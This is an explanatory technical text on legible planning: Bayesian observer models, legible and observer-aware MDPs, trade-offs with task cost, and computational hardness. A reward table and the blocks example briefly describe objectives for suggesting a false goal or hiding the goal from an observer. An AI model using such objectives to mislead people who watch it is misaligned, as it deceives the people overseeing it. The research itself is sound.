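| Left | −5 | −7 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.88 |
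| Straight | −4 | −4 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.50 |
| Right | −7 | −5 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.12 |

Going straight is best for both goals, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart. An agent bound for A can raise her belief in A to 0.88 by going left, though this lowers its expected reward by 1. She expects an agent bound for A to go left only about a quarter of the time, but that is more than seven times as often as she expects it from an agent bound for B, and only this ratio affects her belief.

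The same thing happens in Miura and Zilberstein's version of a maze from the 2009 study. The agent has nine actions and makes its goal, A, clearer by going south first. With β = 1, the observer gives this move a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. If she began undecided between the two and could see the action, her belief in A would rise to about 0.62. A move that made no sense for either goal would have the same effect if its two probabilities had the same ratio. Like the observer in the path formula, she therefore can't conclude that the agent wants neither goal.

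A higher β makes the detour in the three-action example stronger evidence for A. At β = 2, going left raises the belief in A to 0.98. In the limit of perfect rationality, however, the agent would never go left for either goal, so both products in Bayes' rule are zero and the updated belief is undefined. A legible agent often chooses an action that isn't the best for any goal, so its observer has to allow for imperfect rationality.

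### When the observer cannot see the action

So far the observer has seen which action the agent chose, but often she sees only where it ends up. Suppose the agent has three actions, which aim for the cells to the left, straight ahead and to the right. Each action reaches its intended cell with probability 0.8 and slips to each of the other two with probability 0.1. We keep the same Q-values and assume they already include the expected loss from slips.

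An agent in the left cell may have chosen left and succeeded, or chosen one of the other actions and slipped. The observer has to add up these possibilities:

P(s′ | s, θ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s, θ)

The sum runs over all the actions the agent might have taken. For the left cell it gives

- 0.8 × 0.259 + 0.1 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.035 ≈ 0.282 if the goal is A
- 0.8 × 0.035 + 0.1 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.259 ≈ 0.125 if the goal is B

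Her belief in A is therefore 0.282 / (0.282 + 0.125), or about 0.69, compared with 0.88 when she could see the action. If the agent is heading for B, the most common reason for it to be in the left cell is that it tried to go straight and slipped.

Slips like this weaken every signal the agent can send. The left action was 7.4 times as likely under A as under B, but the left cell is only 2.3 times as likely. More generally, suppose each action has the same outcome probabilities whatever the goal. The ratio of an outcome's probability under A to its probability under B is then a weighted average of the same ratios for the actions that could have led to it, so no outcome can be stronger evidence than the most informative action.

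The agent also has less control over what the observer believes. If it chooses left, it has a one in ten chance of landing in the cell on the right, which would lower her belief in A to 0.31. Choosing left leads to a belief in A of 0.64, averaged over the three cells. The detour still carries a penalty of 1, but it raises her belief by only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.38 when she could see the action. An agent that goes straight may also shift her belief by accident, in either direction.

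The type of failure matters as well as its frequency. If the agent stayed where it was whenever a move failed, as in Faria and colleagues' maze, an observer who saw it in the left cell would know that it had chosen left, and her belief would be 0.88 again. If it hadn't moved, she would learn nothing about its goal, since every action fails equally often, but she would only have to wait for a successful move to get equally strong evidence.

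Hiding the action also changes the effect of β. The next table gives the observer's belief in A after the agent goes left, first when she sees the action and then when she sees only that the agent is in the left cell.

| β | Probability of choosing left if the goal is A | Belief in A, action seen | Belief in A, only the cell seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
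| 1 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.02 | Over 0.99 | 0.53 |

If the observer sees the action, a higher β always makes the detour more convincing, but if she doesn't, raising β above about 1 makes it less convincing. At β = 4, she expects an agent bound for A to choose left less than 2 per cent of the time, while an agent that tries to go straight lands in the left cell 10 per cent of the time, so she takes the detour for an accident. This is a problem for legible planning because the more competent an observer thinks an agent is, the less she infers from a deliberate detour that could have been a slip. The problem wouldn't arise if left were the best action for A, because she would then expect the agent to choose it.

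If the observer is also unsure which cell the agent is in, she has to track goals and states together, as the observer does in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025).

### How well the update matches people

In their 2020 paper, Miura and Zilberstein justify the softmax observer by citing evidence that the observer's beliefs agree with average human ratings. The evidence comes from three experiments by Baker and colleagues, which support the general approach better than they support this particular observer.

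In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. They were told the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation stopped before the dot reached its goal, and people rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The simplest used the softmax observer with one fixed goal. Another allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed the alien to visit one other place first. The last was a simple rule based only on the most recent movement.

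Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it, and the shortest route to B went through the gap. When the alien walked around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps suited both goals equally. They seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule based on the latest movement did not predict this preference. If the alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B, whereas the fixed-goal observer still rated A as more likely because of the earlier evidence.

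In the second experiment, 16 other people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal up to four times and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
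|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest movement counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model fits very well in each experiment, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* cites later work in which models of this family closely matched how people infer beliefs, preferences and habits. However, the model that assumes one fixed goal, as the BST update does, fitted worst in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues chose some of their paths to separate the models, and in the first experiment all four models made similar predictions on most trials. This similarity also explains why a rule that uses only the latest movement came so close to the best model there.

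These results matter for legibility because a legible agent deliberately leaves the shortest route. If people think the agent's goal may change, an early signal becomes weaker evidence over time. Suppose the observer whose belief in A rose to 0.88 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the agent will switch goals before its next move. Her belief in A falls to 0.69 before she sees anything more. In the third experiment, people became more convinced that the alien had a stop to make when it repeatedly detoured through the same place, and more so when the detour was longer. A robot that makes the same legible detour every day may therefore persuade its colleagues that it has an errand at the turning point.

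The experiments don't settle the value of β. The fixed-goal observer fitted best at 0.5 in the first two experiments, while the best-performing model had a β of 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people expected a less reliable agent in the second experiment, partly because the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. They also suggest that the paths in the third were less erratic. Miura and Zilberstein cite the study for their choice of β = 1, which is within this range, but the experiments don't specifically support it.

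The fit also changes little with β. Baker and colleagues tried six values from 0.25 to 4 in the first experiment of their 2007 paper, and the fixed-goal observer's correlation with people's ratings stayed between 0.78 and 0.83. In the three-action example, the observer's belief in A after seeing the action goes from 0.62 to over 0.99 across the same range of β. A high correlation shows that a model's beliefs rise and fall with people's, but the model can still be consistently too confident. An agent that relies on such a model to make its observer 90 per cent sure of its goal may misjudge how large a detour it needs.

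The 2007 paper includes the sum over unseen actions, but none of the aliens ever slipped. Both studies assumed that every movement went as intended, so seeing a movement revealed the choice behind it. Baker and colleagues list this among the assumptions people plausibly make about such scenes and say that future research should test it. Miura and Zilberstein added the random veering to the maze. People may well discount accidents roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

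### An observer who looks only one step ahead

To use Q-values, the observer must work out how the rest of the task would go for every goal. Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr, in *Legible Action Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, think it highly unlikely that people can do this while assembling something with a robot. Their observer also uses a softmax but judges each action by its immediate reward.

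This works only if the immediate reward differs between goals. In the four-cell grid, every attempt to move has a reward of −1 whatever the goal, so an observer who looked one step ahead would learn nothing from the first move. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by including in the reward a measure of how closely the half-built object resembles the finished one.

Their observer also tends to keep her current belief about the agent's goal. She believes in one goal at a time, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly she sticks to it. If there are two goals, A and B, this number is 0.8, and an action considered alone would point to A with probability 0.88, then an observer who believed the goal was B would switch to A with probability only 0.65. An observer who already believed it was A would keep that belief with probability 0.97.

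People's judgments in the maze with a gap in the wall are some evidence that observers are not this short-sighted, because people compared whole routes and remembered which one the alien had passed up. But they could see the entire maze at once, with the alien's trail drawn on it, and had no other task. Someone who is choosing and placing parts herself may not look as far ahead.

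## Planning over the observer's beliefs

An agent that knows how an observer updates her belief can predict what she would think after each of its actions. It can then plan for her belief the same way it plans for its own position. Miura and Zilberstein built their 2020 model, the legible MDP, on this idea.

### The legible MDP

A legible MDP has the same actions as the task's ordinary MDP, called the underlying MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the world and b is the observer's belief. The initial state pairs the agent's starting point with the observer's belief before the agent moves.

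When the agent takes an action, chance picks the next world state s′, with the same probabilities as in the underlying MDP. The BST update then gives her new belief b′. Nothing about b′ is random once s′ is known, because the agent assumes that it knows her initial belief, her β and her formula. The reward is

r = −dist(b′, b*)

where b* is complete certainty in the true goal θ*. The reward is therefore never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the observer gets closer to the truth. It doesn't include the rewards of the task.

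The agent can use any measure of distance between beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein use Euclidean distance, which with two goals comes to √2 × (1 − b(θ*)). They mention as an alternative the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here reduces to −log b(θ*). The two are nearly equal when the observer is undecided (0.71 and 0.69), but if she gives the true goal a probability of only 0.01, they are 1.40 and 4.61. An agent using the Kullback–Leibler divergence would therefore take more care to avoid being badly misread.

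The value of a pair satisfies the same kind of equation as in any MDP:

V(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a, θ*) [−dist(b′, b*) + γ V(s′, b′)]

The discount factor γ here can differ from the one in the underlying MDP. Setting it below 1 makes early beliefs count more, as the decreasing weight f(t) does in the score for robot paths.

In the four-cell grid, suppose the robot is heading for B and the observer sees its actions, has a β of 1, and starts undecided, with a belief in B of 0.5. If the robot tries to go up, her belief rises to 0.81 and the reward is −0.27. If it tries to go right, her belief falls to 0.36 and the reward is −0.90. If the robot tries to go up and the move fails, it stays at the bottom left, but the pair of position and belief changes from (bottom left, 0.5) to (bottom left, 0.81). If it tries to go up again, her belief rises to 0.95.

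In this model, ordinary moves can bring the observer very close to certainty but never all the way, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability under every goal. Miura and Zilberstein therefore consider an extra action, "declare", which an agent can take only at its own goal and which ends the task. An agent with a different goal could not have declared there, so the observer becomes certain only then. Every step before declaring carries a penalty, which gives the agent a reason to finish, but that incentive is sometimes weak. With two goals and a belief of 0.99 in the agent's true goal, the penalty for another step is only 0.014.

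### Why the best action depends on what the observer believes

Miura and Zilberstein put the observer's belief into the state because the best policy depends on it. In an example with three goals, A is straight ahead of the agent, B is ahead on the left and C is ahead on the right. The agent is going to A and can walk in a left or a right lane. The observer expects an agent going to A to use each lane half the time, one going to B to use the left lane 90% of the time, and one going to C to use the right lane 90% of the time.

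| Observer's belief in A, B and C | Belief in A after left lane | Belief in A after right lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The agent does best to keep away from whichever rival goal the observer currently suspects. A policy based only on the agent's position would choose the same lane whichever of the two rivals she suspected, so it would choose wrongly for one of them.

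With two goals and visible actions, the same action raises the observer's belief most right away, whatever she currently believes, but it raises it less when she is already confident. In the earlier three-action example, going left raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88, but from 0.95 it would raise it only to 0.99. An agent that also wants to avoid detours might well go left when the belief is 0.5 but not when it is 0.95.

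This flexibility makes the planning problem much larger, because the same cell can now appear with countless different observer beliefs. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) reduces these beliefs to a regular grid.

### The general model

In 2021 Miura and Zilberstein generalised the legible MDP to the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and three further parts:

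- a set of types Θ, which may be goals, intentions or capabilities;
- a belief function B, which turns any history of states and actions into a belief over the types;
- a reward R(s, a, b), which may depend on that belief as well as on the state and action.

The agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, B(hₜ)), where hₜ is the history up to time t. The legible MDP is roughly the case in which B is the BST update and R is the negative distance from the observer's belief to certainty in θ*.

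B need not follow Bayes' rule. Miura and Zilberstein point out that the formula for robot paths and the planner-based methods of goal recognition could both serve as B. If the observer is Bayesian, her current belief contains everything about the past that affects her next one, but with an arbitrary B the agent may have to remember the whole history. The 2021 model assumes that the observer sees everything. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) removes this assumption.

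Changing the reward while leaving the rest of the model alone produces quite different behaviour:

| Aim of the agent | Reward for a belief b |
|---|---|
| Make its goal clear | Minus the distance from b to certainty in θ* |
| Look purposeful (explicability) | −b(θ₀), where θ₀ is an added type that acts at random |
| Suggest a false goal | b(false goal) |
| Hide its goal | The entropy of b, plus the task reward |
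| Show that it can do something | b(capable) |

Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about the agent's goal, and is highest when she thinks every goal is equally likely. An agent rewarded only for entropy could hide its goal by standing still, so its objective must also include the task reward.

The capability reward leads the robot to take some actions just to show what it can do. In one example, the observer doesn't know whether a robot can handle an oddly shaped block well. Lifting the block carries a penalty of 1 for a robot that can and 3 for one that can't. The robot first picks up the block and puts it down again. Lifting it only when the job required it would reveal little, because a clumsy robot would have to lift it then too. If its reward has no other term, the robot may keep picking up the block indefinitely.

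Rewards can also be added together. When Miura and Zilberstein combine legibility with explicability in the maze, the agent makes a smaller detour.

### Stacking blocks in the right order

In Stochastic Blocks World, a robot has four lettered blocks and must build a tower that spells a word from the bottom up. The word is ARMS, but the observer knows only that it is either ARMS or RAMS. The robot always succeeds in picking up a block, but when it tries to put one on another, the block falls onto the table with probability 0.1. Each action costs 1.

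Miura and Zilberstein report that a robot planning only to complete the task first takes S off the block underneath, which would make just as much sense if the goal were RAMS. The most legible policy instead starts by putting R on A. This is a step towards ARMS, but a robot building RAMS would have to take R off again.

They don't list the probabilities, but we can calculate them for a simple starting arrangement in which A, R and M are on the table and S is on M. Stacking one block on another takes 2/0.9, or about 2.22, actions on average. Spelling either word takes three such stackings plus two actions to move S out of the way, or about 8.67 actions on average. With β = 1 and an undecided observer, the possible first actions compare as follows.

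| First action | Extra cost if the word is ARMS | Extra cost if the word is RAMS | New belief in ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up S | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pick up R | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Pick up A | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |

The robot can make its goal clear here without extra work by doing the most informative part of the job first. A robot designed to hide its goal would start with S and could keep the observer undecided until it had to touch A or R.

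When the robot then tries to put R on A, the observer's belief in ARMS rises to 0.98, even if the block falls, because she saw the attempt. If she had seen only that R was back on the table, she would have had to consider that the robot might have put it there on purpose, and her belief would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.65.

### A car at a crosswalk

The hidden type can also be what the agent knows. In Miura and Zilberstein's crosswalk problem, a pedestrian wants to tell whether an approaching car is aware of her. The car's position runs from 0 to 30 and its speed from 0 to 4, and at each step it can change its speed by up to 2. The pedestrian's position runs from 0 to 10, and she moves forward by 1 with probability 0.9 at each step. The two collide if she is between 4 and 8 while the car is between 17 and 21.

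The car receives a penalty of 1 per step at a speed of 2 or 3, and 5 per step at any other speed. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, but an unaware car plans as if this penalty did not exist. An unaware car has no reason to slow below 2, so a car that does is probably aware. The most legible policy for an aware car is to start braking immediately and continue until it stops.

The low β of 0.25 in the driving problems keeps the observer from overreacting to these penalties. If two actions differ only in one step at an uncomfortable speed, the observer considers the worse one less likely by a factor of 2.7. If they differ by one percentage point in the chance of a collision, the factor is about 12 for an aware car. With β = 1 these factors would be 55 and 22,000, and the observer would treat almost any small imperfection as proof of one type or the other.

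In a second version, the car knows how far the crosswalk is from the pedestrian, but she doesn't. If the crosswalk is far enough from her that the car doesn't have to slow down, the most legible policy is to accelerate, because a car would gain little by speeding up if the crosswalk were closer to her. It would probably have to stop for her anyway.

In both versions the pedestrian keeps walking the same way whatever the car does. This is odd, since the usual reason for showing her that the car will stop is to help her decide when to cross. Miura and Zilberstein admit that the assumption isn't strictly true but consider it reasonable for planning, because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian rather than the reverse. Their car is therefore rewarded for what she believes, but never for any use she makes of that belief.

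### When being clear ruins the task

An aware car that stops well before the crosswalk gives up a good deal of comfort and time to make its behaviour legible. The loss could be much larger. Miura and Zilberstein noted in 2020 that a maximally legible policy can perform arbitrarily badly at the task.

The reason is again that only the comparison between goals affects her belief. Suppose going left in the three-action example carried an extra penalty of 100 for both goals. An agent heading for A would then lose 101 by going left instead of 1, yet the belief in A would rise to 0.91, slightly more than without the penalty. However large the penalty, an agent that cared only about legibility would still go left.

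The same paper gives a driving example in which a blue car is waiting to turn left across the path of a red car that does not intend to yield. The red car makes this clear by accelerating before the intersection. But if it maximises legibility alone, it may not stop when the car in front of it slows down, and would then hit that car.

### Allowing only small losses in each state

Miura and Zilberstein's remedy is to restrict the agent to actions that are nearly optimal for the task. In every state, the agent may take action a only if

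V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

where V* and Q* are the values in the underlying MDP for the true goal, so the left side is what the agent loses by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. Among the policies that obey this rule, it chooses the most legible one. With δ = 0 it can only choose between actions that are equally good for the task, as in the blocks example. A very large δ allows everything.

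In the three-action example, an agent heading for A loses nothing by going straight, 1 by going left and 3 by going right. The detour to the left is therefore available only when δ is at least 1.

A more common way to balance two objectives is a constrained MDP, which limits the expected loss of the policy as a whole. To compare the two approaches, suppose the agent faces the same three-way choice at three junctions in a row, with the same Q-value differences each time and an observer who starts undecided.

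| Limit on the loss | What the agent does | Expected total loss | Average belief in A after each junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each state | Goes left every time | 3 | 0.88, 0.98, 0.998 |
| 1 for the whole trip | Goes left once, at the first junction | 1 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 0.5 in each state | Never goes left | 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.5 for the whole trip | Goes left at the first junction half the time | 0.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |

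The limit for the whole trip makes the agent take its detour at the start, where it helps most. The limit in each state is cruder. At 1 it allows a third detour that costs as much as the first but raises the belief by less than 0.02, and at 0.5 it rules out all detours.

Research on planning with several costs has found the same weaknesses. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein discuss local action restriction, which has the same form as the δ rule. They say it rules out too many actions, and that its solutions can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy under a limit that applies to the policy as a whole. They also show that the best policy under such a limit may have to be random, like the one in the last row of the table. In their example, a limit of 0.3 lets the agent take an otherwise forbidden route 30 per cent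 of the time, which cuts its second cost from 1.0 to 0.7.

Small losses can also add up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, prove that if each action may lose up to η, the total discounted loss is at most η/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 1 per action, the total loss could reach 20. To guarantee a total loss of at most 1, the agent would have to set the tolerance to 0.05, which may be too small to allow anything useful.

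Without discounting there is no such guarantee. On an open grid where every move succeeds and carries a penalty of 1, a step away from the goal loses 2, one for the step itself and one for coming back. The agent can never take such a step if δ is 1.9, but if δ is 2 it can walk away from its goal indefinitely, because each step is judged as if the agent were about to turn round.

Miura and Zilberstein chose the δ rule because it is easier to compute. The standard method for constrained MDPs, linear programming, needs variables for every state the agent might reach, and in a legible MDP that includes every belief the agent might cause the observer to hold. The δ rule uses only the Q-values of the underlying MDP, which the agent has to compute anyway to predict what the observer will think.

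A limit in each state also has a safety advantage over a limit on the expected loss of a whole policy, which can allow a small chance of disaster. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, a total limit of 10 would permit a 1 per cent risk of collision in a single manoeuvre. A per-state limit of δ = 1 would forbid any action that raised the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points, even in states that rarely arise. This is how the rule would keep the red car from hitting the car in front, though it would still permit a long series of slightly risky actions.

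A third option, which Miura and Zilberstein used in later work, is to add the two rewards with a weight λ between 0 and 1: λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (belief reward). With equal weights, the agent at the three junctions goes left only once. The first detour reduces the total distance from certainty by 1.62, which outweighs the 1 it loses in task reward, but a second would reduce that distance by only another 0.29. Someone still has to choose λ, which means deciding how many seconds of delay a given change in the observer's belief is worth. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* reports initial evidence on whether people interpret legible behaviour better.

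### Choosing between actions and messages

Some agents can also make their goals clear by speaking, flashing their lights or showing a sign. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) extends the OAMDP so that the agent chooses both an action and a message at every step. The message can be "nil", which means the agent stays silent. A message does not affect the physical world, but it changes the observer's belief and may carry a penalty.

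The observer needs a rule for interpreting messages as well as actions. In the main version, she expects the agent to send a true message with probability α, send a false one with probability ε, and otherwise stay silent. She considers all true messages equally likely, and likewise all false ones. She multiplies the probability of the message by the probability of the action and applies Bayes' rule as before.

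One of their examples is a maze with five possible goals, A to E, each either blue or green and either a square or a circle. The agent is going to C, a green square. With their experimental values of α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the message "green" has a probability of 0.2 if the goal is green and 0.05 if it is blue, so it multiplies the odds of green against blue by four. For comparison, the detour in the three-action example multiplied the odds by 7.4.

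The agent first moves north-east, which is efficient for reaching A, C and E but not B or D. The observer can't tell from this movement which of A, C and E is the goal. The message "green" then makes E less likely, and "square" makes A less likely, which leaves C as the most likely goal. Neither the route nor either message would have been enough on its own to identify C.

Miura and Zilberstein explain that the agent delays saying "green" until the observer has largely dismissed D, which is also green, because she would otherwise believe strongly in A, C and D. Their own update doesn't seem to support this reason, since Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever the order of the evidence, and an early "green" would have raised the belief in C from 0.20 to 0.29 if she began undecided among the five. Waiting could still make sense if messages are costly and later costs are discounted,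 or if the agent might turn out not to need the message.

Messages are particularly useful when actions often fail. In another example, a robot arm sorts rubbish, and the observer doesn't know whether it understands that water bottles belong in recycling or thinks they go in the trash. If a bottle lands in the trash, the robot could have misclassified it or missed the recycling bin. If the arm hits the intended bin 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time, an undecided observer who sees the bottle land in the trash would lower her belief that the robot understands recycling from 0.5 to 0.25. If the robot had also signalled "recycle", her belief would be 0.73, using the same α and ε. Whether the signal is worth sending depends on the penalty for sending it and on how often the arm misses.

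This observer assumes that the agent doesn't know it has an audience, so she treats its messages as true or false remarks made more or less at random. She therefore learns nothing from silence, which she considers equally likely for every goal in the maze, or from the agent's choice of one true message over another. People, however, often draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said but didn't. Miura and Zilberstein leave open how much of this reasoning the agent should expect. Their paper on messages reports no tests with people, unlike *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021).

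## Why planning over beliefs is hard to compute

In the crosswalk problem, the car's reward at each step depends on what the pedestrian believes, and her belief depends on everything the car has done so far. A planner therefore has to consider how the car got to where it is.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The car has five actions (its possible changes of speed), and each has two outcomes, because the pedestrian either moves forward or stays where she is. That gives up to 10 histories after one step, 100 after two and ten billion after ten. A planner that checked a million histories per second would need almost three hours for ten steps and about three million years for twenty.

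Without the observer, the same problem is small. The car has 31 positions and 5 speeds, and the pedestrian has 11 positions, which makes 1,705 states. Value iteration, the standard method for an MDP, calculates the best expected total from every state with one step left, then uses those results to do the same with two steps left, and so on. Ten steps take about 170,000 small calculations.

Value iteration works only if an action's expected reward in a given state is always the same. In a legible MDP, the reward also depends on what the observer already believes. In the four-cell grid, the reward for the robot's first attempt to go up was −0.27. If the move fails and the robot tries again, the reward for the same action in the same cell is −0.08, because the observer was already fairly sure of B. Value iteration therefore can't store a single number for going up from that cell.

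If the observer follows Bayes' rule, some histories lead to the same belief and the planner can treat them alike. Suppose an agent faces the earlier choice between left, straight and right at ten junctions in a row. There are 59,049 possible sequences of actions but only 21 possible final beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more times the agent went left than right. This overlap is unusually large because every junction provides the same evidence. On a road or in a maze, the probabilities change from state to state, so far fewer histories lead to exactly the same belief.

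### Why POMDP solvers don't help

OAMDPs closely resemble POMDPs, since the agent plans over beliefs in both. In a POMDP these are the agent's own beliefs about the state, whereas in an OAMDP the agent knows the state and plans over the observer's beliefs about the agent.

This affects what the agent can plan to achieve. Suppose a POMDP agent thinks a key is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer. It can plan to look for the key, but it can't plan to find it on the left, because its future belief in "left", averaged over everything it might see, is still 0.5. An OAMDP agent that is going to A, however, can choose an action that will definitely raise the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88.

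Miura and Zilberstein explain that an OAMDP can't be written as a POMDP by adding the agent's type to the hidden state and treating each move as an observation. In a POMDP, the probabilities of all the observations that could follow an action must sum to 1. Once the agent has chosen an action and reached a new state, only one observation is possible, so its probability must be 1, not the probability the observer gave to the agent's choice, such as 0.26 for going left. Transparent planning uses a similar model that is called a POMDP, though it doesn't update beliefs through observations either.

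The difference also rules out the usual POMDP algorithms. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues write in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* that many of the best ones rely on the value being piecewise linear and convex in the belief. If finding the key is worth 10 and the agent thinks it is in the left drawer with probability p, opening the left drawer is worth 10p and opening the right one 10(1 − p). Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and the higher line at each p gives the best value the agent can get. A solver only has to store the lines, known as α-vectors, to compute the value of any belief. Planning more steps ahead adds more lines, but they stay straight.

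Miura and Zilberstein point out that α-vectors may not work in an OAMDP, because they require a reward that is linear in the belief and an OAMDP can use a nonlinear one, such as the negative Euclidean distance from certainty about the true goal. Suppose there are three goals and the first is the true one. The beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) each have a reward of −0.71, but the belief halfway between them, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), has a reward of −0.61. If the reward were linear, it would be −0.71 there too.

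With two goals, this distance is linear in the belief, but Bayes' rule still makes the value nonlinear. Suppose an agent whose goal is A has one step remaining and moves left. If the observer's belief in A was 0 before the move, the reward is −1.41, and if it was 1, the reward is 0. If the reward were linear, a belief of 0.5 would give −0.71, but it gives −0.17. Bayes' rule doesn't cause this nonlinearity in a POMDP, because the agent weights each updated belief by the probability of the observation under its old belief, which cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. In an OAMDP, the probability of each outcome doesn't depend on the observer's belief, so the denominator doesn't cancel.

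Researchers have extended the POMDP approach to ρ-POMDPs, in which the reward depends on the agent's own belief. The extension covers convex rewards, such as a reward for being certain, but legibility rewards are not convex. In the example with three goals, the reward at the belief halfway between two others is higher than the average of the rewards at those two, whereas a convex reward would be at most equal to that average.

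An OAMDP's value can jump between neighbouring beliefs when an action is possible for only one goal, as *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* notes. For example, if the agent declares at its goal, an observer who gave that goal a probability of one in a million becomes certain of it, but if she gave it a probability of zero, Bayes' rule is undefined. A solver therefore can't safely assume that similar beliefs have similar values.

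### The assumptions that make the problem simpler

An OAMDP may be hard to solve, but it is a simplified version of a harder model, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which is the general model for an agent that reasons about another agent's mind. An I-POMDP agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the models other agents use. Those models can include beliefs about the first agent, and so on down to a fixed depth.

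Miura and Zilberstein show that an I-POMDP becomes an OAMDP under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|
| The observer is passive and has only one action, which does nothing. | It can't plan for her reactions. |
| The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons. | It can't allow for doubt about her β, say, or learn it from watching her. |
| The observer sees every state and action. | It can't take account of a blocked view. |
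| The agent sees every state. | It can't allow for faulty sensors. |
| The reward depends only on the state, the action and the observer's belief about the agent's type. | It can't be rewarded for anything else about her, such as what she believes about the rest of the world. |

Their proof follows the agent's knowledge step by step. At the start, the agent knows the state and how the observer thinks. After each action it sees the new state, knows that the observer has seen it too, and can work out her new belief. The agent therefore only ever has to consider one combination of physical state and observer's mind, whereas an ordinary I-POMDP agent would have to assign probabilities to many.

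The first assumption probably limits the agent the most. Miura and Zilberstein note that an agent with a full multi-agent model can decide not to be legible when legibility wouldn't help anyone, whereas an OAMDP agent will keep signalling to a pedestrian who has already turned away. But the assumption means the designer doesn't have to specify how every pair of actions by the agent and the observer would change the world.

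The third assumption is stricter than necessary. In Miura and Zilberstein's own maze, the observer sees only the cells the agent visits, not its actions. The agent can still calculate the observer's belief because it knows everything she has seen.

In their 2024 paper on messages, Miura and Zilberstein describe the remaining layers of reasoning as levels. An agent at level 0 doesn't know that anyone is watching. The observer, at level 1, imagines that kind of agent, and the agent at level 2 plans for her belief. An observer at level 3 would realise that the agent was trying to influence her, and an agent at level 4 would plan for that. The definition of an OAMDP allows a level 3 observer, but their examples stop at level 2.

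### How hard it is in the worst case

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size. They usually study yes-or-no questions. Miura and Zilberstein ask whether any policy for a given OAMDP has an expected total reward of at least a given threshold over a given number of steps. The policy may depend on the whole history. They assume a Bayesian observer, because an arbitrary belief function could make the problem even harder.

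They prove that this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for OAMDPs would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and few computer scientists think one exists.

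A moderate amount of memory is enough because the planner doesn't have to store all ten billion histories. It can follow one to the end, go back a step and try the next, keeping only the best total so far at each choice and a running average at each chance event. For ten steps, it stores ten sets of these values. The proof assumes that the number of steps isn't enormous compared with the size of the problem and that calculating the reward doesn't take too much memory.

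Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is also at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. They start with logical statements such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", where each variable is either true or false. Deciding whether such statements are true is known to be PSPACE-complete when they can have any number of variables. The proof turns each statement into an OAMDP in which chance sets the "for every" variables and the agent sets the "there is" variables.

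The state records only the agent's latest choice, but the truth of the statement depends on all of them. The observer's belief records the earlier choices. She considers one type for each variable, and she thinks an agent of type x would never enter the state "x is false". If the agent does enter it, her belief in type x drops to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. If the agent enters "x is true" instead, her belief in type x stays above zero. Her final belief therefore gives the value of every variable.

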